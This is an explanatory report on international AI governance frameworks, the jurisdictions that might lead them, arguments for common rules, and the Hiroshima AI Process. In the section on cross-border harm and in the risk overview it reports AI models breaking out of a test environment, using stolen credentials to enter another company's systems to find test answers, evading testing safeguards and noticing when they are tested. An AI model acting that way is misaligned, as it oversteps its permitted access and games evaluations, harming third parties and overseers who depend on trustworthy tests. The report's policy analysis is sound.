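# Common international frameworks for AI risk and which jurisdictions might lead them

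## What an international framework for AI risk is

An international framework for AI risk is a set of principles, rules or procedures that several governments jointly adopt to deal with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. A few frameworks create legal duties, but most consist of promises, guidance for companies, or arrangements for sharing technical work. Early ones set out general ethical principles for AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, adopted its principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021. Efforts aimed at the most advanced systems multiplied from 2023, after ChatGPT made the technology famous. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) puts the number of AI governance initiatives worldwide at 2,220 in November 2025, including national ones, and reports that 118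 countries had no part in any of the international ones.

### Frontier models

Frameworks that deal with the most serious harms mostly concern frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images, whereas older systems did only one.

The term "frontier AI" entered diplomacy in November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the AI Safety Summit. The *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with specialised systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

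The boundary moves under any such definition. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026, even though the text has not changed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, acknowledges this. It defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold for model size or training compute, and includes the agents and robots that developers build on top of the models. This looseness is convenient for a declaration, because the text does not go out of date, but it is a problem for a law. A company has to know before release whether a duty applies to it, so legislators need a measurable threshold, which will itself become outdated.

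### The risks

Official texts list much the same dangers, which fall into three groups: misuse, loss of control and wider social harm. The fullest account is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Governments worry most about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In one competition that the experts cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups already use such tools. The evidence on weapons is less direct. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Misuse is harder to contain with open-weight models,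 whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall them and users can remove the safeguards.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Based on evidence up to December 2025, the experts judged that existing systems were not capable of it. They also reported that models had become more likely to notice when they were being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. By September 2026, political leaders were using stronger language. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published, states that its signatories had recently seen AI systems get around testing safeguards and gain unauthorised access to real-world systems. These incidents fall short of loss of control as the experts define it, because their definition requires that nobody has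 a clear path to regaining control, but such behaviour could lead to it.

Wider social harm covers damage from the spread of AI through society that involves neither an attacker nor a system escaping human control, including lost jobs, weakened judgement and widespread false information. The scientific report calls these "systemic risks", but European Union law uses the term differently, to mean risks of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model itself. A model that could help someone make a pathogen therefore poses a systemic risk under EU law, while the scientific report classes that risk as "malicious use".

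The newest declaration, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), focuses mainly on misuse and loss of control. In the Dutch government's text, its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with "particular focus" on cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) misuse and on risks from growing autonomy. The declaration does not mention jobs. Qiao and colleagues, writing with a largely Chinese group of contributors, include social effects as well as misuse and loss of control, so the two sides differ little in the risks they name.

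### The measures

The same few measures recur in almost every framework. Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities and failures before release. Independent evaluation is assessment by qualified people who do not work for the developer. Incident reporting means telling authorities or other governments about serious failures and near misses. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safeguards or consultations begin. Verification is any way for one party to check that another is keeping its commitments.

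All five appear in the September 2026 call. The leaders want mandatory testing before release and enough access for evaluators to do their work. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross a capability threshold.

Few governments could do much of this now. Qiao and colleagues examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that most were fairly strong on institutions but much weaker on testing and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

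### Five kinds of instrument

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) describe a mix of ethical principles, codes of conduct, European legislation, a network of testing institutes, technical standards and a treaty. They think this variety is healthy. A useful way to judge how much a given text matters is by whom it can oblige to act and what it can oblige them to do.

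A political declaration records what governments agree on. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed one at Bletchley along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", undertake to act "as appropriate", and accept that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. A government that signs and then does nothing breaks no law and faces embarrassment at worst. Stronger wording does not make a declaration binding. The signatories of the Paris Call, who include company chiefs as well as heads of government, "commit" to a good deal, but the French safety group CeSIA still said the text lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

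Governments use voluntary codes to address companies directly. In October 2023, for example, the G7 group of large advanced economies agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of the most advanced systems. Organisations may endorse the code, making a public promise that critics and customers can hold them to. Developers that have not endorsed it have no obligations under it. Legislators sometimes copy a code's contents into law later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into legal requirements.

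Technical standards and testing networks deal with how to measure a model's behaviour and leave open what to allow. The main network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks (some have other names, such as the UK's AI Security Institute). The network cannot make a company hand over a model, but it can produce agreement on test methods. This has commercial as well as scientific value, because a developer needs to run a test only once if two governments trust it. This is the simplest form of interoperability, in which countries with different rules accept the same evidence or procedures, so that companies don't have to repeat compliance work for each jurisdiction. A technical standard becomes compulsory only where a law or a contract refers to it.

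Domestic law can bind companies, including foreign ones. The European Union's AI Act applies to businesses that place AI systems on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers that sell there. Camelli and de Mooij contrast the EU's binding testing requirements with the American reliance on executive orders, voluntary disclosure and non-binding guidance. A domestic law's reach over foreign companies depends on their wanting customers in that market, so the AI Act does not cover a model that its developer never brings to Europe.

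A treaty binds the states that ratify it, while signing it only expresses an intention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's record of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so at least three member states still had to ratify the convention.

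This convention is in force, but it lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will implement the convention through the AI Act, so any effect on European companies will come through domestic law.

Some bodies with "governance" in their names produce no instrument. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for example, governments, companies and scientists compare practices, but the format excludes negotiation, so they do not draft treaties.

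### Four ways to lead

A jurisdiction leads when it causes others to change what they do. It can do this by regulating a large market, convening others, supplying testing expertise, or controlling AI developers or chips.

A jurisdiction with a large market can lead internationally through the rules it sets for companies that sell there. A developer that wants European customers has to meet European requirements, and may find it cheaper to run one safety process everywhere than to keep a separate one for Europe. A change in developers' conduct outside the jurisdiction's market is evidence of this leadership. If developers comply only within the market, or withhold their products from it, the jurisdiction has regulated its own territory without leading others.

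Convening takes much less. Norway and Finland, neither of which is home to a leading developer, launched the September 2026 call. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had backed it by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The host chooses whom to invite, writes the first draft and sets the agenda, but depends on the participants' consent. The presence of the few governments that could obstruct the plan matters more than a long list of signatures, and the signatures matter even less if no work follows the summit.

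Testing expertise is scarcer. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, traces how it spreads. In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to share evaluation data and hold joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Singapore signed an agreement with the UK that November. Canada followed in June 2025, tying both its new institute and the Canadian developer Cohere to the same testing protocols. A government leads in this way if others adopt its methods and trust its results. This kind of leadership depends on developers giving evaluators access to their models, because even the best evaluators can do little without it.

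Control over developers affects access to their models. At Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with the main AI companies, issued a statement on safety testing (UK government, 2023). In it, governments recognised that they have a growing role, under their own laws, in seeing that frontier models "developed within their countries" are externally evaluated. This wording favours countries with a frontier developer, which can legislate rather than ask to take part.

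Control of chips and data centres gives a state similar leverage. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to Camelli and de Mooij, and more than 150 countries have no such centres. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) explain that a country that adopts foreign frontier systems depends on the states that control them, which may restrict the service or withhold the best models. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). A state with this kind of control can secure cooperation from governments that do not share its view of the risks, because they need the supply. It can also block a common rule by refusing to join. Controlling the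 supply does not mean that a state will use its position to make frontier models safer.

### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

- May 2023: The G7 sets up the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan.
- 30 October 2023: G7 leaders announce guiding principles and a voluntary code for AI developers, the National Law Review (2023), in *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct*, reports.
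- 1–2 November 2023: Governments issue the Bletchley Declaration and the statement on safety testing.
- April 2024: The American and British AI safety institutes form a partnership.
- May 2024: Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- 13 June 2024: The EU adopts the AI Act.
- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe's AI convention receives its first signatures.
- September 2024: UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact.
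- November 2024: The international network of AI safety institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- 3 February 2026: The second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- 16–20 February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit, on the dates in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).
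- 15 May 2026: The Council of Europe (2026) receives the EU's ratification of the AI convention.
- 1 July 2026: The UN scientific panel issues its preliminary report.
- July 2026: Scheduled date of the first UN Global Dialogue, in Geneva.
- 21 September 2026: Leaders publish the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
- 23 September 2026: The UN Security Council meets on AI.
- 9 November 2026: Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration, which the Élysée (2026) titles *Paris Call for AI safety and security*.
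- 16 November 2026: News outlets report the San Francisco Declaration by the United States and nine partners.

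## Arguments for and against common rules

Almost every legal duty on AI developers comes from domestic law, which a government can add to without other countries' agreement. Supporters of adding common rules give four reasons: harm crosses borders, competition rewards the laxest regulator, divergent rules make companies repeat the same work, and small states cannot test frontier models alone. Each reason faces a serious objection, but how much the objection matters depends on the rule. An objection that is decisive against a worldwide licensing system may hardly matter for a shared incident report.

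### Harm across borders

A country with excellent rules can still be harmed by a model trained under poor ones. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mostly Chinese group, argues that single countries struggle to constrain AI and that none can avoid its effects. Its figures do not fully support this. The EU's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 attacks in the year to June 2024, of which 322, about 3%, hit several member states. An attack on one state can come from another, but the count includes cyberattacks that did not involve AI. Documented AI incidents rose from roughly 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but far more people also began to use AI and report on it during that period.

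An event in July 2026 is better evidence for common rules. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A duty that begins when a model goes on the market would not have covered the prototype, and a foreign government would have had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. Foreign governments therefore have to trust the developer's home state or reach an agreement with it.

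Critics answer that nobody yet knows which rules work. A treaty is harder to amend than a statute, because the other parties have to consent, so a mistake in it may last for years. Negotiators could easily make such a mistake when choosing a threshold. Regulators often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, took 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard and expected it to rise so that it would still cover only a few systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed to start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, ten thousand times lower. They pointed out that developers get more capability from the same computation every year,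 which is a reason to lower a threshold over time.

With experts that far apart, a number in a treaty would probably be wrong. Governments can deal with this by agreeing on who may change the number. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows parties to revise the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, although this moves the political fight to whatever body revises them. Delay also has a drawback, because Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as chips spread and more suppliers appear. The objection is a good one against detailed technical limits, but it is much weaker against a duty to tell other governments when a model escapes from a test, because few governments would later regret accepting that duty.

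### Competition between regulators

A government that demands long tests before release may lose investment to one that does not, so each has a reason to require slightly less testing than its neighbours. The sums involved are large, as roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and those shares make up about a third of the country's wealth, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Common rules would remove the advantage of laxer requirements, at least among the states that adopt them.

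States that stay outside common rules could still gain, and in Washington this argument is mainly about China. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it, as reported by Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Scher and colleagues similarly think an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. But they would bring China into the agreement, whereas Sacks would regulate less.

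The objection is strongest against rules that cause long delays. A month of testing uses up at most a sixth of a six-month lead, and less if the developer trains its next model in the meantime, whereas a halt of several years would use up all of it. The strength of the objection also depends on which countries stay out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up. An agreement can therefore work without most countries for some time, but a strict one without China would be at risk within months.

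### An illustration with two states

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. Two states each earn 6 from AI, and each decides whether to be strict or lax. A lax state takes 3 from a strict rival because business moves to the lax state. Each lax state also adds an expected harm H (the size of the damage multiplied by its probability) to both states.

| Harm H from each lax state | Both strict | Lax, rival strict | Strict, rival lax | Both lax |
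|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | −1 | −2 |

The table gives the payoff to one state. When H = 2, a state does better by being lax whether its rival is strict (7 against 6) or lax (2 against 1). Both states reason this way and end up with 2 each, although they would get 6 each if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that binds both states to be strict would solve it.

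In general, a state that goes lax gains 3 and loses H, whatever its rival does. If H is above 3, each state is strict out of self-interest and needs no agreement. If H is 0, two lax states earn the same as two strict ones, so an agreement gains them nothing. If H is between 0 and 3, an agreement is worth 2H to each state.

Suppose the two governments disagree about H. One believes it is 4 and stays strict on its own. The other believes it is 0, so it goes lax and expects 9. Signing would reduce that to 6, so the second government refuses, and it sees no problem that a common rule would solve. Governments that disagree about the size of the risk can therefore also disagree about whether rules are needed. Real estimates do differ this much. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ABC News'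 *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%.

A deal is still possible in this case. The worried government would gain 7 if its rival became strict, and the rival would lose 3 by its own estimate. Compensation worth between 3 and 7 would leave both better off by their own estimates. The compensation could be access to chips.

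The model assumes that strict rules disadvantage a state only if its rival is lax. If complying lowered each state's payoff by 1, an agreement would benefit them only when H was above 0.5, so a bad rule against a small risk would do net harm. The model also leaves out differences in power between states, their repeated dealings and their ability to cheat in secret. Neither state in it cares about being ahead for its own sake, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins".

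The assumption that the harm from each lax state adds up is also a strong one. If one lax state is instead enough to cause a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 10, two lax states get −4 each. A state that becomes strict alone falls to −7, since it loses business and suffers the disaster anyway. But if its rival is strict, a state that goes lax falls from 6 to −1. Each state now does best by matching the other, so it would choose to be strict if it were assured that its rival would too. This version fits the views of the most worried people better than the first, because they too believe that slowing down alone is useless.

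### The cost of divergent rules

A developer that sells in several jurisdictions may have to describe the same model to several authorities, each with its own definitions of terms such as "systemic risk". This expense is probably modest for the largest companies. Belfield expects compliance to take a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model, because only a few companies train such models, and only once or twice a year. Repeated testing is more wasteful because it takes up evaluators' time, and few people can do their work.

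One argument against common rules is that countries learn more by trying different ones. In the summer of 2026, the American government was holding back individual models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. Sacks prefers product liability, which lets people sue after they are harmed, to official approval before release. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Nobody yet has good evidence on which of these approaches prevents more harm, and a single rulebook would have tested only one of them.

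Governments learn little from policy experiments, though, unless they measure the results in the same way. If two countries define an incident differently, nobody can tell which has fewer. Governments can keep different rules and still agree on definitions, test methods and report formats, which would also save companies most of the repeated work. Experiments are useful only when a failure is survivable and stays in the country that chose the policy. People worried about loss of control doubt that AI failures would meet these conditions.

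### Testing by small states

Testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and the developer's cooperation, and most governments are short of all three. Qiao and colleagues found testing to be a weak point even in countries with fairly strong institutions. A small state acting alone can copy another country's law, but it cannot check whether a developer's safety claims are true. A common system would give it test results it could not produce itself.

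Common rules could entrench whichever companies are ahead when governments write them. Large companies can absorb compliance costs that would stop a newcomer, and their leaders have been asking for common standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called in 2026 for an international body to set protocols for new models, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft endorsed the idea, according to CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued on 28 July that broad access to AI protects people from control by a handful of companies and governments (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) summarises his case). He also has an interest in the outcome, because Meta is one of the largest developers.

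In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who wants international cooperation on safety, rejects the charge of bad faith. He vouches for the sincerity of the colleagues he knows and suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly out of fear. He may well be right about his colleagues, but a rule that people sincerely support can still shut out competitors. Belfield has a better answer: set the threshold so high that the rules cover only the five to ten largest companies, leaving start-ups below it with no extra burden.

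Countries can become entrenched as well. A small state that accepts foreign test results depends on the governments and companies that produce them. But it depends on them even without common rules, and then it usually sees less of the evidence. Whether an agreement improves its position depends on details such as access to full results and a vote on test methods.

### The July 2026 staff statement

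On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement based on the competition argument. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would allow the world to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet or specify what the technology and institutions should be.

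akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list that evening in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. The total included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the list had grown to 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a rough calculation that signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The list therefore shows that many senior people hold this view, but it is weak evidence of what the average employee thinks. Notably few signatories came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX.

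OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply to CNN. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. Some critics called the request a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, thought the statement was progress but too soft, and wanted it to include an option to "stop". The blogger thought many signatories would not have signed if it had included that word. This is likely, because several signatories said they opposed a halt or did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary.

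Politicians mostly responded to a later and stronger demand, made on 12 September, when Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Musk agreed in public. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, though he accepted there could be some guardrails. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, wanted a meeting with industry leaders and saw no need for panic. Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves and stop asking for something in return. Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was too divided to act and that global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.

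The sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI also wanted the companies to move first. In a letter of 4 September, which the New York State Assembly (2026) posted online, they urged the companies to set up a pacing framework among themselves at once, because they considered a catastrophe possible and coordination probably the only way to prevent one. Companies could start without a treaty, but competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast they develop products, as one OpenAI signatory noted. An agreement among American companies would also not bind Chinese ones.

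### Two worked-out proposals

Belfield and Scher et al. describe in detail the kind of mechanisms that the statement did not specify. Both proposals would control AI through chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make them. They differ most in how they would use that control and when China would join.

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes four institutions that governments could build one after another. The first is domestic regulation of companies that train models above the compute threshold. These companies would notify the government before a training run, share test results, protect the model from theft and report on how they use large data centres. Over time, they would also have to assess risks, undergo audits and perhaps get official permission to train or release a model. A company that refused to comply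 would not be allowed to gather enough chips to train such a model.

The second institution is an International AI Agency, which would align the national systems, monitor them and help spread the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement between states, which would bar countries without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. Under the fourth, the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models together in secure facilities. Agreements with adversaries come last.

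Belfield acknowledges that his plan depends on chips remaining the bottleneck. If better algorithms reduced the computation required, or developers learned to spread training over many small sites, his institutions would make much less sense. The threat to withhold chips works on countries that need to import them and have no other supplier. It gives China, which already faces American export controls, little reason to join and a strong reason to make its own chips. The World Internet Conference report says that such controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have reduced willingness to cooperate.

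Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose a coalition led from the start by the United States and China. It would prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The coalition would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Some models from 2025 exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, used about four times that much training compute. People could keep using existing models.

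The demands extend far beyond the big developers. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Researchers would have to stop some work on algorithms, since better algorithms could replace larger training runs. Member states would use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed outside and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

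Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up useful technology, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable and that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. The main objection is that governments that do not share this view of the risk have no reason to accept such large drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. The plan would also entrench incumbents more firmly than Belfield's would, because companies that already had powerful models could keep selling them while no newcomer could legally train one as powerful.

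Policing research may be the hardest part, because an idea for a better algorithm, unlike a chip, can be sent by email. The proposal was meant to take effect before AI could automate AI research, and by June 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. If existing models can help find better algorithms, leaving them in use weakens a limit on new training.

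### The comparison with nuclear institutions

Belfield models his agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. He models his chip agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civil nuclear technology. The comparison is fair for the training stage, because frontier data centres are huge, expensive and hard to hide. Their supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Belfield reports that the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

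AI is less like nuclear weapons once a model has been trained. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, but a thief can copy a finished model at almost no cost. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. The computation needed for a given AI capability also falls each year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. Nuclear inspectors can roughly distinguish a power station from a warhead, even though enrichment serves both. But the same AI model may be able to both repair software and break into it, so a state cannot as easily accept the benefits and renounce the danger.

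Common institutions may also take too long to build. The nuclear system took decades, and Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, wrote that many experts thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was plausible within two years. If those experts are right, governments would have to start with measures they can agree on quickly, such as incident reports and shared tests, long before an inspectorate exists.

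## Japan and the Hiroshima AI Process

Governments can agree on some measures quickly if none of them has to pass a law. Japan held the rotating G7 presidency in 2023 and used the May summit in Hiroshima to start a process on generative AI. In October the G7 leaders welcomed a set of principles and a code of conduct for developers, and in December they endorsed the complete package.

The package has four parts, according to *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The first is an OECD study of the opportunities and risks of generative AI. The second is a set of twelve guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI systems. The third is a code of conduct that gives developers more detailed instructions on eleven of those principles, omitting the one on responsible use. The fourth is a set of joint projects on matters such as labelling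 AI-generated content.

Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University explains in CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 paper that the Japanese government helped fund, that Japan cannot set standards through technological dominance, as the United States can, or drive global standardisation, as the EU can. It has therefore tried to get larger powers to agree on core principles without having to change their laws. The G7 suited this purpose because most companies that develop advanced AI are in its member countries, although it left out Chinese companies.

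Later presidencies continued the process. In 2024 Italy and the other G7 members asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies apply the code. The OECD tried out a questionnaire that summer and launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025. A second version followed in May 2026, under the French presidency.

### The code of conduct

Most of the code's eleven actions concern finding and controlling risks. Developers should test a system at several points, particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the dangers to look for: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems and critical infrastructure, discrimination, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. It also lists models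 that copy themselves or train other models, an unusually specific reference to loss of control for a diplomatic text of 2023. After release, developers should look for misuse and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying rewards. They should restrict access to model weights (the trained parameters) and guard against theft by their own employees. They should also use watermarks or similar marks to help users recognise AI-generated content, and protect personal data and copyright.

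Two actions deal with openness. Developers should publish a report on every significant new release, with details of their safety evaluations and red-teaming results. They should also share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other companies, governments and researchers.

The remaining actions concern safety research, work on problems such as climate change and disease, and the development of international technical standards. These aims are worthy but so general that hardly any developer could be shown to have ignored them.

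The whole code is somewhat vague. Under the code, testing should ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", but the G7 set no level at which a risk becomes unreasonable and no threshold for which systems count as advanced. CSIS concluded in 2024 that the code was not specific enough to be useful as practical guidance, and recommended common definitions and standard formats for reports and incidents. The vagueness probably helped the G7 agree quickly. Each jurisdiction may apply the actions in its own way, so no government had to change its law.

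### The reporting framework

Companies can use the OECD's voluntary questionnaire to show how they apply the code. It is open to developers, providers and users of advanced AI, though the original rules required them to be in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation.

The organisation then answers the questions. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on matters such as how the organisation identifies risks, protects its systems, handles incidents and tells people that content comes from AI. Many companies were unsure whether to describe one model or the whole firm. The OECD (2026) explains that Version 2.0 therefore has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, along with a simpler format for small businesses and new material on AI agents.

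The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full under its name, without checking them first. The OECD's list of reports carries a warning that recognition under the scheme's brand does not certify compliance with the code. Organisations are supposed to update their reports every year. A company that never reports, or stops after one year, is missing from the list but faces no penalty and can still sell its products.

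At the end of November 2026 the list contained 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 25 published in 2025 and 35 in 2026. About two thirds of the organisations that reported in the first year had filed again. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have taken part, as have Japanese firms such as NTT and Fujitsu, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean school. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have not. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list six months later. The French developer Mistral was among those that had not.

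Some companies use their reports to show governments that they are ready for regulation, while others use them to reassure business customers, according to feedback gathered by the OECD. The staff who write the reports may benefit most. *G7 AI transparency reporting* notes that several participants told the OECD the exercise had clarified who was responsible for what and made technical, legal and executive teams talk to each other.

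The reports are less useful to outsiders. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the 24 reports available by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most answers were general and hard to verify, and many did not distinguish a company's current practices from its plans. Companies described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave short answers with links to their own documents, which they can change at any time.

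About half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and professional chat groups, so awareness in the wider industry is probably lower. Brookings, the think tank that published the study, receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which have filed reports. One of the study's contributors has since moved to Amazon. However, the study's criticisms are unlikely to have pleased those companies.

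Bogen and colleagues recommend more figures, a core of standard questions and disclosure of whether anyone independent has audited the answers. Participants in the first round strongly opposed any ranking of reports, saying it would penalise honesty. They have a point, since a company that admits a failure would look worse than one that hides it. But customers cannot reward the safer company unless they can identify it, and the current reports seldom let them do so.

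### The Friends Group

Japan set up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the process, including those outside the G7. It began with 49 countries and regions, mostly OECD members, and had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026, according to Bogen and colleagues. A parallel Partners Community had 27 members, made up of companies and international organisations. Governments that join the Friends Group take on no legal duties.

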